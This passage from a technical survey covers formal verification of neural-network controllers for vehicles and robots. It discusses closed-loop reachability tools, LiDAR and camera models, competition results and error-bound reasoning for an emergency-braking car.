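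g = 1/2 + xt/4 − (xt)³/48 + e, with e between 0 and 0.01

The polynomial records how g depends on x, much as a zonotope's generators record which values vary together. A plain interval for g would lose this information.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on two small control problems. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The researchers split the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. The proof failed for the remaining interval, and a simulation from its edge scored 88. They also proved that a quadrotor drone stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 control steps. The drone proof took between 11 and 59 minutes for each of 16 sets of starting positions.

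Neither network had more than 20 neurons per layer, and both took a few state variables as input rather than sensor data. In a separate test on networks alone, with up to ten layers, Verisig's running time grew linearly with the number of layers, while the time for an integer-programming encoding grew exponentially.

### The cost of a convolution layer

According to Ivanov and colleagues, the encoding also applies to convolutional networks. The convolution layer considered earlier, with 64 channels of 56×56 values, has 200,704 outputs. If a sigmoid followed it, the encoding would need 401,408 variables, but Flow* could handle only a few hundred.

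Later layers can reuse these variables, so depth adds few variables, but the widest layer determines the total number. In a convolutional network, this is usually one of the first layers. Sharing weights also doesn't make the encoding smaller. The layer has only 36,864 kernel weights, but each output has its own weighted input and therefore its own differential equation. The reset before the mode would have to compute 200,704 weighted sums with about 113 million terms in total.

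Most convolutional networks also use ReLU, which doesn't fit the encoding. The same construction would give g(t) = ReLU(tx) = t·ReLU(x), so the mode would need ReLU(x), the value it is supposed to compute, as its rate of change. An automaton could instead have one mode for each combination of active and inactive neurons. A layer of N neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations, and for 200,704 neurons 2ᴺ has more than 60,000 digits. Stable neurons reduce the number of combinations, but only if the range of inputs is small.

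### A racing car with LiDAR

In *Case Study*, the same group (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) applied Verisig to a controller that reads raw sensor data. They trained networks to steer an F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, through hallways with right-angled turns. The car's LiDAR sends out 1,081 laser rays, a quarter of a degree apart, and measures the distance to the nearest surface along each. The network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

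The plant model has four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The throttle is constant and the top speed is about 2.4 m/s. For the sensor, Ivanov and colleagues could write down an exact equation, because a hallway consists of flat walls in known places. Let φ be the direction of a ray relative to the hallway, with negative angles to the right. Near a right turn, the reading depends on which of four walls the ray hits:

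| Direction of the ray | Wall | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| φ ≤ θᵣ | Right wall | dᵣ / cos(90° + φ) |
| θᵣ < φ ≤ −90° | Near wall of the next hallway | d_b / cos(180° + φ) |
| −90° < φ ≤ θₗ | Wall ahead | dₜ / cos φ |
| φ > θₗ | Left wall | dₗ / cos(90° − φ) |

The angles θᵣ and θₗ are the directions of the two corners, and each d is the car's perpendicular distance to a wall. The car's position determines all of these values.

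This equation does for LiDAR what the function P does for a camera. It is much simpler than any camera model, but it still causes two difficulties. One is that it divides by a cosine. Suppose the car is 0.75 metres from a wall. A ray at 10 degrees to the wall travels 4.32 metres before hitting it, and a ray at 9 degrees travels 4.79 metres. One degree of uncertainty in the heading therefore makes this reading uncertain by almost half a metre, but makes the reading of a ray perpendicular to the wall uncertain by only about a tenth of a millimetre.

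The other difficulty is determining which wall each ray hits. The analyser works with a set of possible positions and headings, and a ray that points near a corner may hit one wall from some of them and another wall from the rest. The automaton then needs a separate mode for each case, and the analyser has to follow each path through the rest of the drive. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

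### Forty rays out of 1,081

The car starts somewhere in a range 20 centimetres wide and drives for seven seconds, which takes it around one turn. The safety property is that it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons, to use 21, 41 or 61 rays. They divided the starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and tried thinner slices if the proof failed.

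Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers with 21 rays and neither of the controllers with 61 rays. It nearly verified one of the two with 41 rays, but two of the 100 slices were still running after 24 hours. Each slice took 3.3 hours on average, or about two weeks in total on a single processor core. This limit of about 40 rays is less than 4 per cent of a full scan.

Analysing the network took only about 10 per cent of the running time. The rest was spent on the car and its sensor, so a faster network verifier would have saved little time. Larger networks were not always harder to verify. One controller with 128 neurons per layer took less time per slice than any of the verified controllers with 64, partly because it produced fewer paths than most of them.

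None of the controllers had a convolution layer. Ivanov and colleagues write that convolutional networks are easier to train on such large inputs but harder to verify, because existing tools have to unroll each convolution layer into a fully connected one with many neurons. For example, a layer with 16 channels and one output per ray would have 17,296 neurons for a full scan, compared with 256 in the largest network they verified.

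### Trials in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all 12 of the 21-ray controllers on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The hallway's reflective surfaces caused problems because a ray that bounces off one appears to have met no obstacle. They ran each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall, with the controllers grouped by verification result.

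| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified with 0.5 cm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 verified only with 0.2 cm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, about 90 per cent of runs were safe, and verified and unverified controllers did equally well. That comparison doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. The counts show instead that the sensor equation is fairly accurate when there are few reflections.

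With the surfaces uncovered, two verified controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs. Their proofs were still correct for the model, but its sensor equation does not account for reflected rays. The five controllers that passed with the widest slices were nearly as safe as when the surfaces were covered, so the ease of the proof predicted safety better than whether the controller passed. However, this may be an effect of training, because all five came from one learning algorithm and the two that crashed came from the other.

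A model could include reflections by allowing any ray to report the maximum range of 5 metres, but this would add many paths, since there are 20,349 ways to choose five faulty rays out of 21. In simulations with five missing rays near the turn, one of the verified controllers was safe in only 24 per cent of runs. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a controller that could handle such faults, but failed. Later work on racing cars uses conformal bounds, which estimate the error from data.

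### Passing sets between two analysers

Most current tools don't turn the network into an automaton. They use one analyser for the network and another for the plant, and repeat three steps:

1. The network analyser takes the set of possible states when the controller reads its input, and computes a set that contains every possible command.
2. The plant analyser computes every state the vehicle can reach before the next reading under those commands.
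3. The states possible at the next reading become the new starting set.

This approach works with ReLU, and each analyser can use the set description that suits its task. However, the tool must preserve the connection between states and commands. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −x, and the next state is x + u/2. The next state then equals x/2, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the network analyser returns only the interval from −1 to 1 for u, the plant analyser has to combine every x with every u and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

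The tools therefore pass more than intervals. CROWN-Reach substitutes the linear bounds that CROWN computes for the network into Flow*'s Taylor models. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing the factors to be multiplied together. JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

These three tools and a fourth, immrax, took part in ARCH-COMP 2026, an annual friendly competition for hybrid-system verifiers that has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results on 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. Tools did not have to attempt every instance.

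| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

These counts need qualification. CORA proved the CartPole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, only for a smaller starting set than specified. For immrax, the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which makes it a different system and can change the verdict. Its results table also lists as violated one benchmark that the text describes as verified.

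None of the benchmarks includes perception. Each controller reads at most 12 exact state variables instead of images or LiDAR scans, and no network has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The benchmark closest to the braking car is an adaptive cruise control whose network receives the distance to the car ahead as a number. All four tools took at most 3.2 seconds to prove that when the car ahead suddenly slows down, the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

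Some small systems are hard to verify even without perception. In CartPole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the analysers have to pass sets back and forth 500 times, and the error grows each time. No tool proved the full version or settled a spacecraft-docking benchmark in which the speed limit rises with distance. That condition is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. CORA verified a quadrotor in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes, but JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction.

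The way a controller is trained can also make closed-loop proofs easier. One benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts, although JuliaReach had become much faster. Convolution layers are probably not the main reason images are absent. CROWN-Reach builds on the same methods as α,β-CROWN, which can handle large convolutional networks in isolation. To use such a network in the loop, a tool would also need a camera model.

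### Several vehicles with imperfect sensors

Traffic adds further complexity because the number of mode combinations multiplies with each vehicle. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) present a framework for writing the vehicles, map and sensors in Python-style code. A compiler translates this scenario into a hybrid automaton, and they prove that the automaton's runs correspond exactly to the scenario's. The analyser then explores only the mode combinations that the vehicles can reach.

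A sensor in Verse maps the true state to a set of possible observations. A vehicle may change mode if at least one observation in the set satisfies the guard. In one example, a car starts to change lanes when the car ahead is between 6 and 8 metres away. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the manoeuvre can start at any true distance between 5.5 and 8.5 metres, and the proof has to cover all of them.

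Li and colleagues used Verse on a laptop to analyse a seven-car scenario in 90 seconds, exploring 37 discrete states. They also analysed drones with a neural-network controller. Verse gives up precision for this speed by describing sets as boxes, which lose the connections between variables. On a gearbox benchmark with frequent jumps, Verse's final set was 1,915 times as large as the starting set, compared with 18 times for CORA and 2 times for JuliaReach. The proof about the translation also doesn't cover the engine that computes the motion. The default engine fits its bounds to sampled simulations, so its results vary slightly between runs.

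One of their measurements is relevant to the braking car, whose automaton resets a clock at every image. They made two models of a controller that reads its input 100 times a second. Within a second, the set grew to 105 times its original size when each reading was a jump, but only to 1.2 times when the readings were part of the continuous motion. Jumps make the readings explicit in the analysis, but the tool has to approximate the set again at each one.

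The sensors in these examples return quantities such as position and distance, not images, so no convolution layer is involved. An engineer could describe a camera and its perception network as a sensor with a bounded error, but would have to justify the bound separately.

### Networks as communicating processes

Robot software also consists of components that exchange messages, and some requirements concern the order of these messages rather than the robot's motion. RoboChart is a graphical language for designing such software as state machines. It defines their meaning in CSP, a process algebra that describes a program as processes that synchronise on shared events. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) extended the language with neural networks.

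In this model, every neuron is a group of processes. One process per input multiplies the input by its weight, and another adds up the results, applies the bias and ReLU, and sends the output to the next layer. The main use is to replace a conventional controller with a network and prove that the network's outputs never differ from the controller's by more than a constant ε. The proof divides the input range into small cells and uses Marabou, a network verifier, to check each one. In Attala's example, a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output replaces the tilt-angle controller of a Segway robot.

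The RoboChart extension covers only fully connected ReLU networks. Attala expects convolution to require only minor changes. This is plausible for the definitions, since a convolution layer also computes weighted sums, but the layer with 200,704 outputs would need about 113 million processes just to multiply inputs by weights. Attala, Yan and colleagues presented a later version in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (June 2025), but it also concerns control software. Attala left perception networks to future work, arguing that meaningful specifications for them are hard to write.

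## Modelling the camera so that the loop can be closed

The closed-loop tools in the previous section pass sets of states around the loop. If the network reads images, such a tool also needs every image that the camera might record from those states. A driving simulator can't supply them all, because it renders one image per state and the sets contain infinitely many states. The tool needs a function from states to images whose output it can bound over a whole set at once.

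Such a function also reduces the number of inputs to analyse. If P̂ is a model of the camera P, then g(h(P̂(s))) maps the state s directly to the command, and the state consists of only a few numbers. Tools for controllers that read state variables can then analyse it, although the network is larger. Some researchers derive P̂ from geometry, some compute it from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a place, and others train a network to imitate the camera.

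### The pinhole equations

The simplest geometric model is the pinhole camera, in which light travels in a straight line from each point of the scene through a single small opening. For a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead, the image coordinates are

u = u₀ + fX/Z and v = v₀ − fY/Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length, measured in pixels. If the camera can turn, the model first rotates the point into the camera's axes, which adds sines and cosines.

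Suppose the braking car's camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and the obstacle is 1.5 metres high. At distance d, the obstacle is 750/d pixels high in the image. If the car is between 19 and 20 metres away, the height lies between 750/20 = 37.5 and 750/19 ≈ 39.5 pixels, and these bounds are exact because 750/d decreases as d grows. The equations determine where the obstacle's outline falls in the image, but not the obstacle's colour, the shadows around it or the effect of dirt on the lens.

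### A runway made of two lines

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses the pinhole equations to verify a network that lands an aircraft. It models the runway as two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The camera image is 16 by 16 pixels, and each pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

Writing the camera as a ReLU network lets an ordinary network verifier analyse it together with the controller. However, a ReLU network can't compute the division by Z exactly. Describing the aircraft by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image, instead of by its altitude and distance, moves this division into the aircraft's dynamics. The camera model then only has to decide which pixels the line crosses.

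A line crosses a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four edges. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test only has to compare signs. The expression |a + b| − |a| − |b| is zero if a and b have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs (for a = 3 and b = −1, it is −2). Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a few neurons can compute the expression. The whole test takes 68 neurons per pixel and line, or 34,816 for this tiny image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry calculated all the weights by hand instead of training them.

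The resulting network reportedly produces the same images as the pinhole camera. However, a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so it also needs a threshold step at the end to reproduce pixels that switch abruptly from 0 to 1.

For the closed-loop proof, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. A search over these cubes determined how much the command could vary within a cube before the aircraft might enter an unsafe region in the next 20 steps (two seconds of flight). A network verifier then checked that the landing network's commands stay within that limit. Each check took 76 seconds on average, so checking all the cubes would take about three and a half days. They conclude that the network is safe, but they report running times for at most 600 cubes, and it isn't clear whether they checked the rest. The model also leaves out image noise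 and everything in view except the two lines.

### Scenes made of moving parts

A more flexible geometric model cuts the picture into parts and moves each part separately. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each part a mask, which marks its pixels, and a transformation that depends on the state. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms hanging from a pivot. The upper arm's image rotates by the upper joint's angle, while the lower arm's image rotates by its own angle and shifts to the end of the upper arm.

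The analysis has three stages:

1. An existing tool, DeepG, bounds every pixel of every part between two linear functions of the rotation angles and shifts.
2. CROWN, the method of linear bounds described earlier, combines the parts into bounds on the complete image.
3. CROWN carries these bounds through the controller, and the dynamics then give a box that contains every possible next state.

The camera model combines the parts by blending. If a part of colour c covers a fraction α of a pixel whose background is b, the pixel's value is b(1 − α) + cα. For b = 0.8, c = 0.2 and α between 0.3 and 0.6, the value is 0.8 − 0.6α, which lies between 0.44 and 0.62. Plain interval arithmetic gives a wider range, 0.38 to 0.68, because it treats the two occurrences of α as unrelated, whereas linear bounds keep the connection between them.

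Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets over several steps for Acrobot, Pendulum and CartPole, three standard control tasks. Bounding the 100 by 100 pixel colour images at one step took about 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The sets became looser with every step, and on Acrobot they grew fastest at the highest resolution. This may be due to the controllers, because each resolution needed its own. All the controllers were fully connected networks without convolution layers.

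The method is sound if the picture consists of flat parts that move as the user specified. This assumption is reasonable for a simple computer game but less accurate for the braking car, since a real obstacle shows more of its sides and casts a different shadow as the camera approaches. Estornell and colleagues say their approach suits simulation and would need further guarantees for real scenes.

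### Estimating position from a known sign

Geometry can also help to certify the perception network in isolation. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) considers a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. The network has to estimate the camera's pose (three position coordinates and three angles) from a black-and-white image.

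The camera model represents the object as a set of convex polygons, eight for the stop sign. It projects the corners with the pinhole equations and tests each pixel against each polygon. For every edge it computes a number C whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside the polygon if all the signs agree, which happens exactly when Σ|C| = |ΣC|. As in the runway model, the shape of the object and the camera's data sheet determine all the weights.

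This model then generates the training images, and also a grid of test images at regularly spaced poses. The certified error bound is

(η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ limits how far apart two poses can be if they produce the same image. L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the network. If η and δ are both 0.02, L₁L₂ is 4 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.3. The grid needs many images because a pose has six dimensions. Ten values per dimension require a million images, and halving the spacing multiplies that number by 64.

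The bound holds while the sign is fully visible and the recorded image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues report that estimates from real images, taken with a camera that records changes in brightness, agreed with the bound. They also add a certified detector for scenes that contain other objects. Their result bounds only the perception error, so a closed-loop proof would also need a separate analysis of the vehicle to show that this much error is harmless.

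### Rendering a whole set of images

Most places contain more than two lines or one sign. Gaussian splatting is a popular way to reconstruct a complicated scene from photographs. It represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs, and a computer adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered images match the photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on every image that such a scene can produce while the camera moves within a given range.

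Ordinary rendering moves each Gaussian blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, works out how opaque it is at each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. AbstractSplat replaces the numbers in these steps with ranges and uses CROWN for most of the operations, but two needed new methods.

AbstractSplat has to invert the matrix that describes a blob's shape. For long, thin blobs, a small uncertainty in the matrix causes a large one in its inverse. AbstractSplat therefore expands the inverse as a series around the middle of the range and bounds the remainder. In one example, the standard formula gave a range of size 1.22 and the series gave 0.70, compared with 0.66 from random sampling. Retraining a scene with a penalty on thin blobs also made the bounds much tighter.

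The other is sorting the blobs by depth. If the camera's position is uncertain, several blobs might be in front, and a method that allows for every order can count the same blob more than once. The pixel's upper bound then drifts towards white. AbstractSplat avoids sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs. With aᵢ for the opacity of blob i at the pixel, cᵢ for its colour and dᵢ for its depth, the pixel's colour is

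Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ[dᵢ > dⱼ])

The bracket is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. This formula gives the same colour as sorting for exact inputs and tighter bounds for uncertain inputs. In a scene with three blobs, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

Li and colleagues prove that the true colours always lie within the computed bounds. The next table shows how wide the bounds are. The gap is the distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, averaged over the image. It would be 1.73 if every pixel could be anything from black to white. Sampling can miss extreme colours, so the sampled gap is a lower limit on the true gap.

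| Scene | Largest camera shift (scene units) | Image | Time | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 2, along one axis | 72×72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 | 80×80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Airport | 0.5 | 160×160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Garden | 0.05, along one axis | 100×100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 0.002 | 200×200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

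For the first two scenes, the program split the camera's range into 10 and 20 parts respectively and combined the results. Bounds as wide as the garden's would be of little use for a perception network because they allow most pixels to take almost any colour.

Li and colleagues report that AbstractSplat is 2 to 14 times as fast as an earlier method for scenes made of triangles, with the same precision, but their measurements are more mixed. In one scene AbstractSplat took 84 seconds and the earlier method took 110, a factor of only 1.3. The precision was similar for the smallest camera shifts, but for larger ones AbstractSplat's average gap was two to five times as wide. However, AbstractSplat can handle a camera that turns, which the earlier method can't, and it can also vary the scene, for example by moving the trees.

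They leave closed-loop verification to future work. Speed would be a serious obstacle. At 20 minutes per set of images, a 20-step drive from a single cell of starting states would take almost seven hours, and a typical analysis has thousands of cells.

### A trained generator on the runway

The best-known learned camera model is for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that takes images from a camera on the right wing, converted to greyscale and reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s with a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ.

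The camera model is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a state and two random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from recorded ones with the same state. The recordings were 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, made in the X-Plane flight simulator. The random numbers, called latent variables, represent variation in the image that the state doesn't determine. In particular, the state doesn't include the position along the runway, which determines where the dashes of the centreline appear.

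The first generator used convolution layers. Since most verification tools at the time required fully connected networks, Katz and colleagues trained a smaller, fully connected generator to imitate it. They connected its output to the input of the taxiing network, which gave a single network with four inputs: p, θ and the two latent variables.

They then divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high, and applied the following steps:

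1. For each cell, a network verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
2. The equations of motion give a box that contains every possible next state. Every cell that overlaps the box counts as a possible successor.
3. Cells beyond the runway's edge are unsafe. Working backwards, the program marks every cell that has a marked successor.

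An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway in this model. The marked cells on the runway were near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. A forward calculation showed that from any position on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. This proof holds for unlimited time, because the set of reachable cells stops changing. It also allows the latent variables to take new values at every step, so it covers images that change unpredictably from frame to frame.

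After the first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced flawed images when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1. They restricted both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which removed 36 per cent of the possible pairs. They found that the remaining images matched the recordings about as well as before, but the restriction weakens the result because they chose the input set partly by looking at what the verifier could prove.

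### Joining steps together

The cell method discards the aircraft's position within a cell, and the resulting error accumulates. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) reduced this error for GAN-based models through composition and unrolling. Composition, as Geng and colleagues describe it, treats the dynamics, the generator and the controller as one function. This reduces the error of a single step because the verifier preserves the connection between a state and the resulting command. Unrolling generally means chaining several time steps into one function before computing any bounds.

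A rotation shows why unrolling can help. Suppose that each step turns the state by 45 degrees about the origin, and that both coordinates start between −1 and 1. After one step, the smallest box around the turned square runs from −1.41 to 1.41 in each coordinate. If the tool starts the next step from that box, the bounds grow to −2 and 2. But two steps together make a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself, so analysing both steps at once gives the exact bounds of −1 and 1. Estornell and colleagues also expect tighter sets from bounding several steps at once. However, each additional step makes the network deeper.

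### A generator without random inputs

Latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to images that the camera could record. A verifier therefore has to allow the full range used in training, which produces images that vary much more than real ones. Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables in work first posted in December 2025 and since revised. Their deterministic world model maps each state to exactly one greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels.

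They trained it with a weighted sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the generated and recorded images, with more weight on pixels that matter to the controller. To find these pixels, the software covers one small patch of the image at a time and measures how much the controller's command changes. The control-consistency loss is the squared difference between the controller's commands for the two images. Errors in drawing an obstacle therefore raise the total loss more than errors in drawing the sky.

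The four benchmarks are CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar and an emergency-braking problem in the driving simulator CARLA. Each controller has two convolution layers. Geng and colleagues compared the new model with a GAN on ten sets of starting states per benchmark. In the table, the command error is the average difference between the controller's commands for generated images and for recorded images. The interval is the computed range of the margin by which a run meets or misses its requirement.

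| Benchmark | Command error, GAN | Command error, new model | Interval, GAN | Interval, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

The intervals are between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. Most of the narrowing comes from removing the latent variables, since the model's intervals were nearly as narrow without the control-consistency loss. That loss mainly made the commands more accurate, reducing the command error on MountainCar from 0.248 to 0.018.

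The comparison favours the new model partly because its proof has to cover only one image per state, whereas the GAN's has to cover many. One image is enough in benchmarks where the state determines the picture. For the taxiing aircraft, a model without latent variables would have to draw the runway's centreline dashes in one fixed place for each state, unless the state included the position along the runway. It would also leave out changes in light, which the stochastic world models of Akinwande and colleagues include. Both training losses depend on the controller, so engineers who retrain the controller should also retrain the camera model.

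### Deciding where to split

Even with a good camera model, verification often returns "unknown" for a large cell of starting states. Geng and colleagues distinguish two causes. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe states, so no method can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe. A loose cell contains only one kind, but the computed sets are too wide to show it.

They traced most of the looseness to vision. For starting sets a tenth as wide as the full range, the camera model and the controller caused 83 to 96 per cent of the excess width, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For sets a hundredth of the full range, the camera model and the controller caused 36 to 62 per cent.

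Their program splits mixed and loose cells differently. It first simulates 1,000 runs of the model, which takes about 1.5 seconds, and uses them to estimate the border between safe and unsafe states. It cuts mixed cells across this border. For a loose cell, it tries halving the cell along each dimension in turn, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and compares the commands along the two runs. It then cuts the cell along the dimension for which the commands differ most. The estimates only guide the splitting, so a bad estimate wastes time but can't cause a wrong verdict.

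With a limit of 800 seconds, this rule left 8.18 per cent of the CartPole states undecided, compared with 21.88 per cent when the program halved every dimension. Both runs used the deterministic model, so the improvement comes from the splitting rule, not the change of camera model. The cart's velocity explains much of the difference. It isn't visible in a single image and hardly affects the requirement, but it changes all the later images. A rule based only on the safety border almost never split the velocity and left 63 per cent undecided. In the braking problem, the new rule still left 56 per cent of the starting states undecided, and the next best rule left 61 per cent.

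### From the model to the real camera

All the closed-loop proofs above concern the loop

ŝ(t+1) = f(ŝ(t), g(h(P̂(ŝ(t)))))

which contains the camera model P̂ instead of the camera P. Geng and colleagues state this limit explicitly. A cell labelled "satisfying" means that every run of the surrogate loop from that cell meets the requirement, and it leaves open what the vehicle does with its real camera.

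If the commands for the real and the generated image differed by at most δ in every state the vehicle can reach, the verifier could widen each range of commands by δ before computing the next states. The proof would then also hold for the real camera. None of the closed-loop studies described here proves such a bound, though they do report measurements.

Geng and colleagues measured the average command error on images kept out of the training data. For the braking problem it is 0.025, on a scale where 1 is full braking. Full braking adds up to 10 m/s² of deceleration, so a constant error of this size would change the deceleration by about 0.25 m/s² and the stopping position by half a metre after two seconds. That may be tolerable, but the error on the worst image could be much larger, and a proof would need to account for it. They also ran both loops from 20 starting states. On the braking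 problem, the states in the two loops differed on average by 4.45 per cent of their range, only slightly less than the 5.26 per cent for the GAN.

Katz and colleagues instead measured the distance from each recorded image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Changing one pixel from white to black would give a distance of 1. This measure is good at exposing a generator that has learned only part of the variety in the images. For example, distances were clearly larger for a candidate that could draw the runway only between the dashes. But a distance above zero means that the recorded image is outside the verified set, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover even the training images. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a similar steering angle, because small changes in an image can greatly change a network's output.

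The "real" images in these two studies came from simulators, so the measurements compare one model of the world with a more detailed one. The geometric models avoid training error, but they still assume that the scene contains only what the equations describe. The racing car's LiDAR model also had exact equations, but it left out the reflective surfaces that made two verified controllers crash. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the difference between the two loops as future work, which would make the guarantee probabilistic.

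### Searching for failures instead

Engineers can also leave the simulator in the loop and search for a run that fails, as Dreossi and colleagues did for emergency braking. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) did this for the taxiing aircraft and found sequences of image noise that steer it off the runway. Such a search needs no simplified camera model, and every failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated system. But if it finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have been too short. Katz and colleagues point out that noise doesn't represent changes such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway.

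Reachability analysis, by contrast, covers every state in a cell, but its alarms may be false. The marked cells on the taxiing runway, for example, are only possible failures. A "violating" verdict from Geng and colleagues' program is stronger, because it means that every run from the cell breaks the requirement in the surrogate loop. The real vehicle, however, might not fail from any state in that cell.

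The two approaches work well together because an engineer can take a starting state from a violating cell and replay it in the full simulator. If the simulated vehicle also fails, the controller has a defect that a random search might have taken a long time to find. If it doesn't, the camera model is inaccurate somewhere along that run, and the engineer knows which images to add to its training data.

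## Replacing the network by a bound on its error

Nobody has proved that any camera model matches a real camera, and computing with sets of images is slow. Engineers can leave images out of the proof and reason about the network's estimate instead. They do this with assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard method for large programs. They assume that one component meets a stated condition, prove the rest of the system safe under that assumption, and check the component separately.

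For a vision system, the condition limits the estimate. Let M(s) be the set of estimates that the condition permits in state s. The loop then becomes

s(t+1) = f(s(t), g(z)), for any z in M(s(t))

The camera and the network no longer appear in the model. An estimate z usually consists of a few numbers, so existing closed-loop tools can cover every z in M(s). The proof holds for any network whose estimates always lie in M(s).

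### How much error the braking car tolerates

A car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. As before, the car covers one metre between images and starts braking at the first image whose distance estimate is at most D. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε metres.

1. At the image before, the estimate was above D, so the true distance was more than D − ε.
2. The car then travelled one metre, so braking starts with more than D − ε − 1 metres left.
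3. Stopping takes 10 metres, so the car stops more than D − ε − 11 metres from the obstacle.

The car is therefore safe if D ≥ 11 + ε, provided it starts more than 11 metres away. The next section proves the same result in a logic for hybrid systems. With D = 13 metres, the car remains safe with errors of up to 2 metres. A larger error can cause a collision. For example, if the error is 2.1 metres at a true distance of 10.95 metres, the estimate is 13.05 metres and the car doesn't brake. At the next image it has 9.95 metres left, which is too little to stop in.

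The tolerance depends on the whole vehicle. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², stopping takes 12.5 metres and D must be at least 13.5 + ε, so a threshold of 13 metres is too low even with perfect perception.

A uniform limit of 2 metres is also stricter than necessary. The car takes exactly one image at a true distance of more than 10 and at most 11 metres. If it brakes at that image or earlier, it stops in time. The following condition is therefore enough to prevent a collision:

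if 10 < d ≤ 11, the estimate is at most 13

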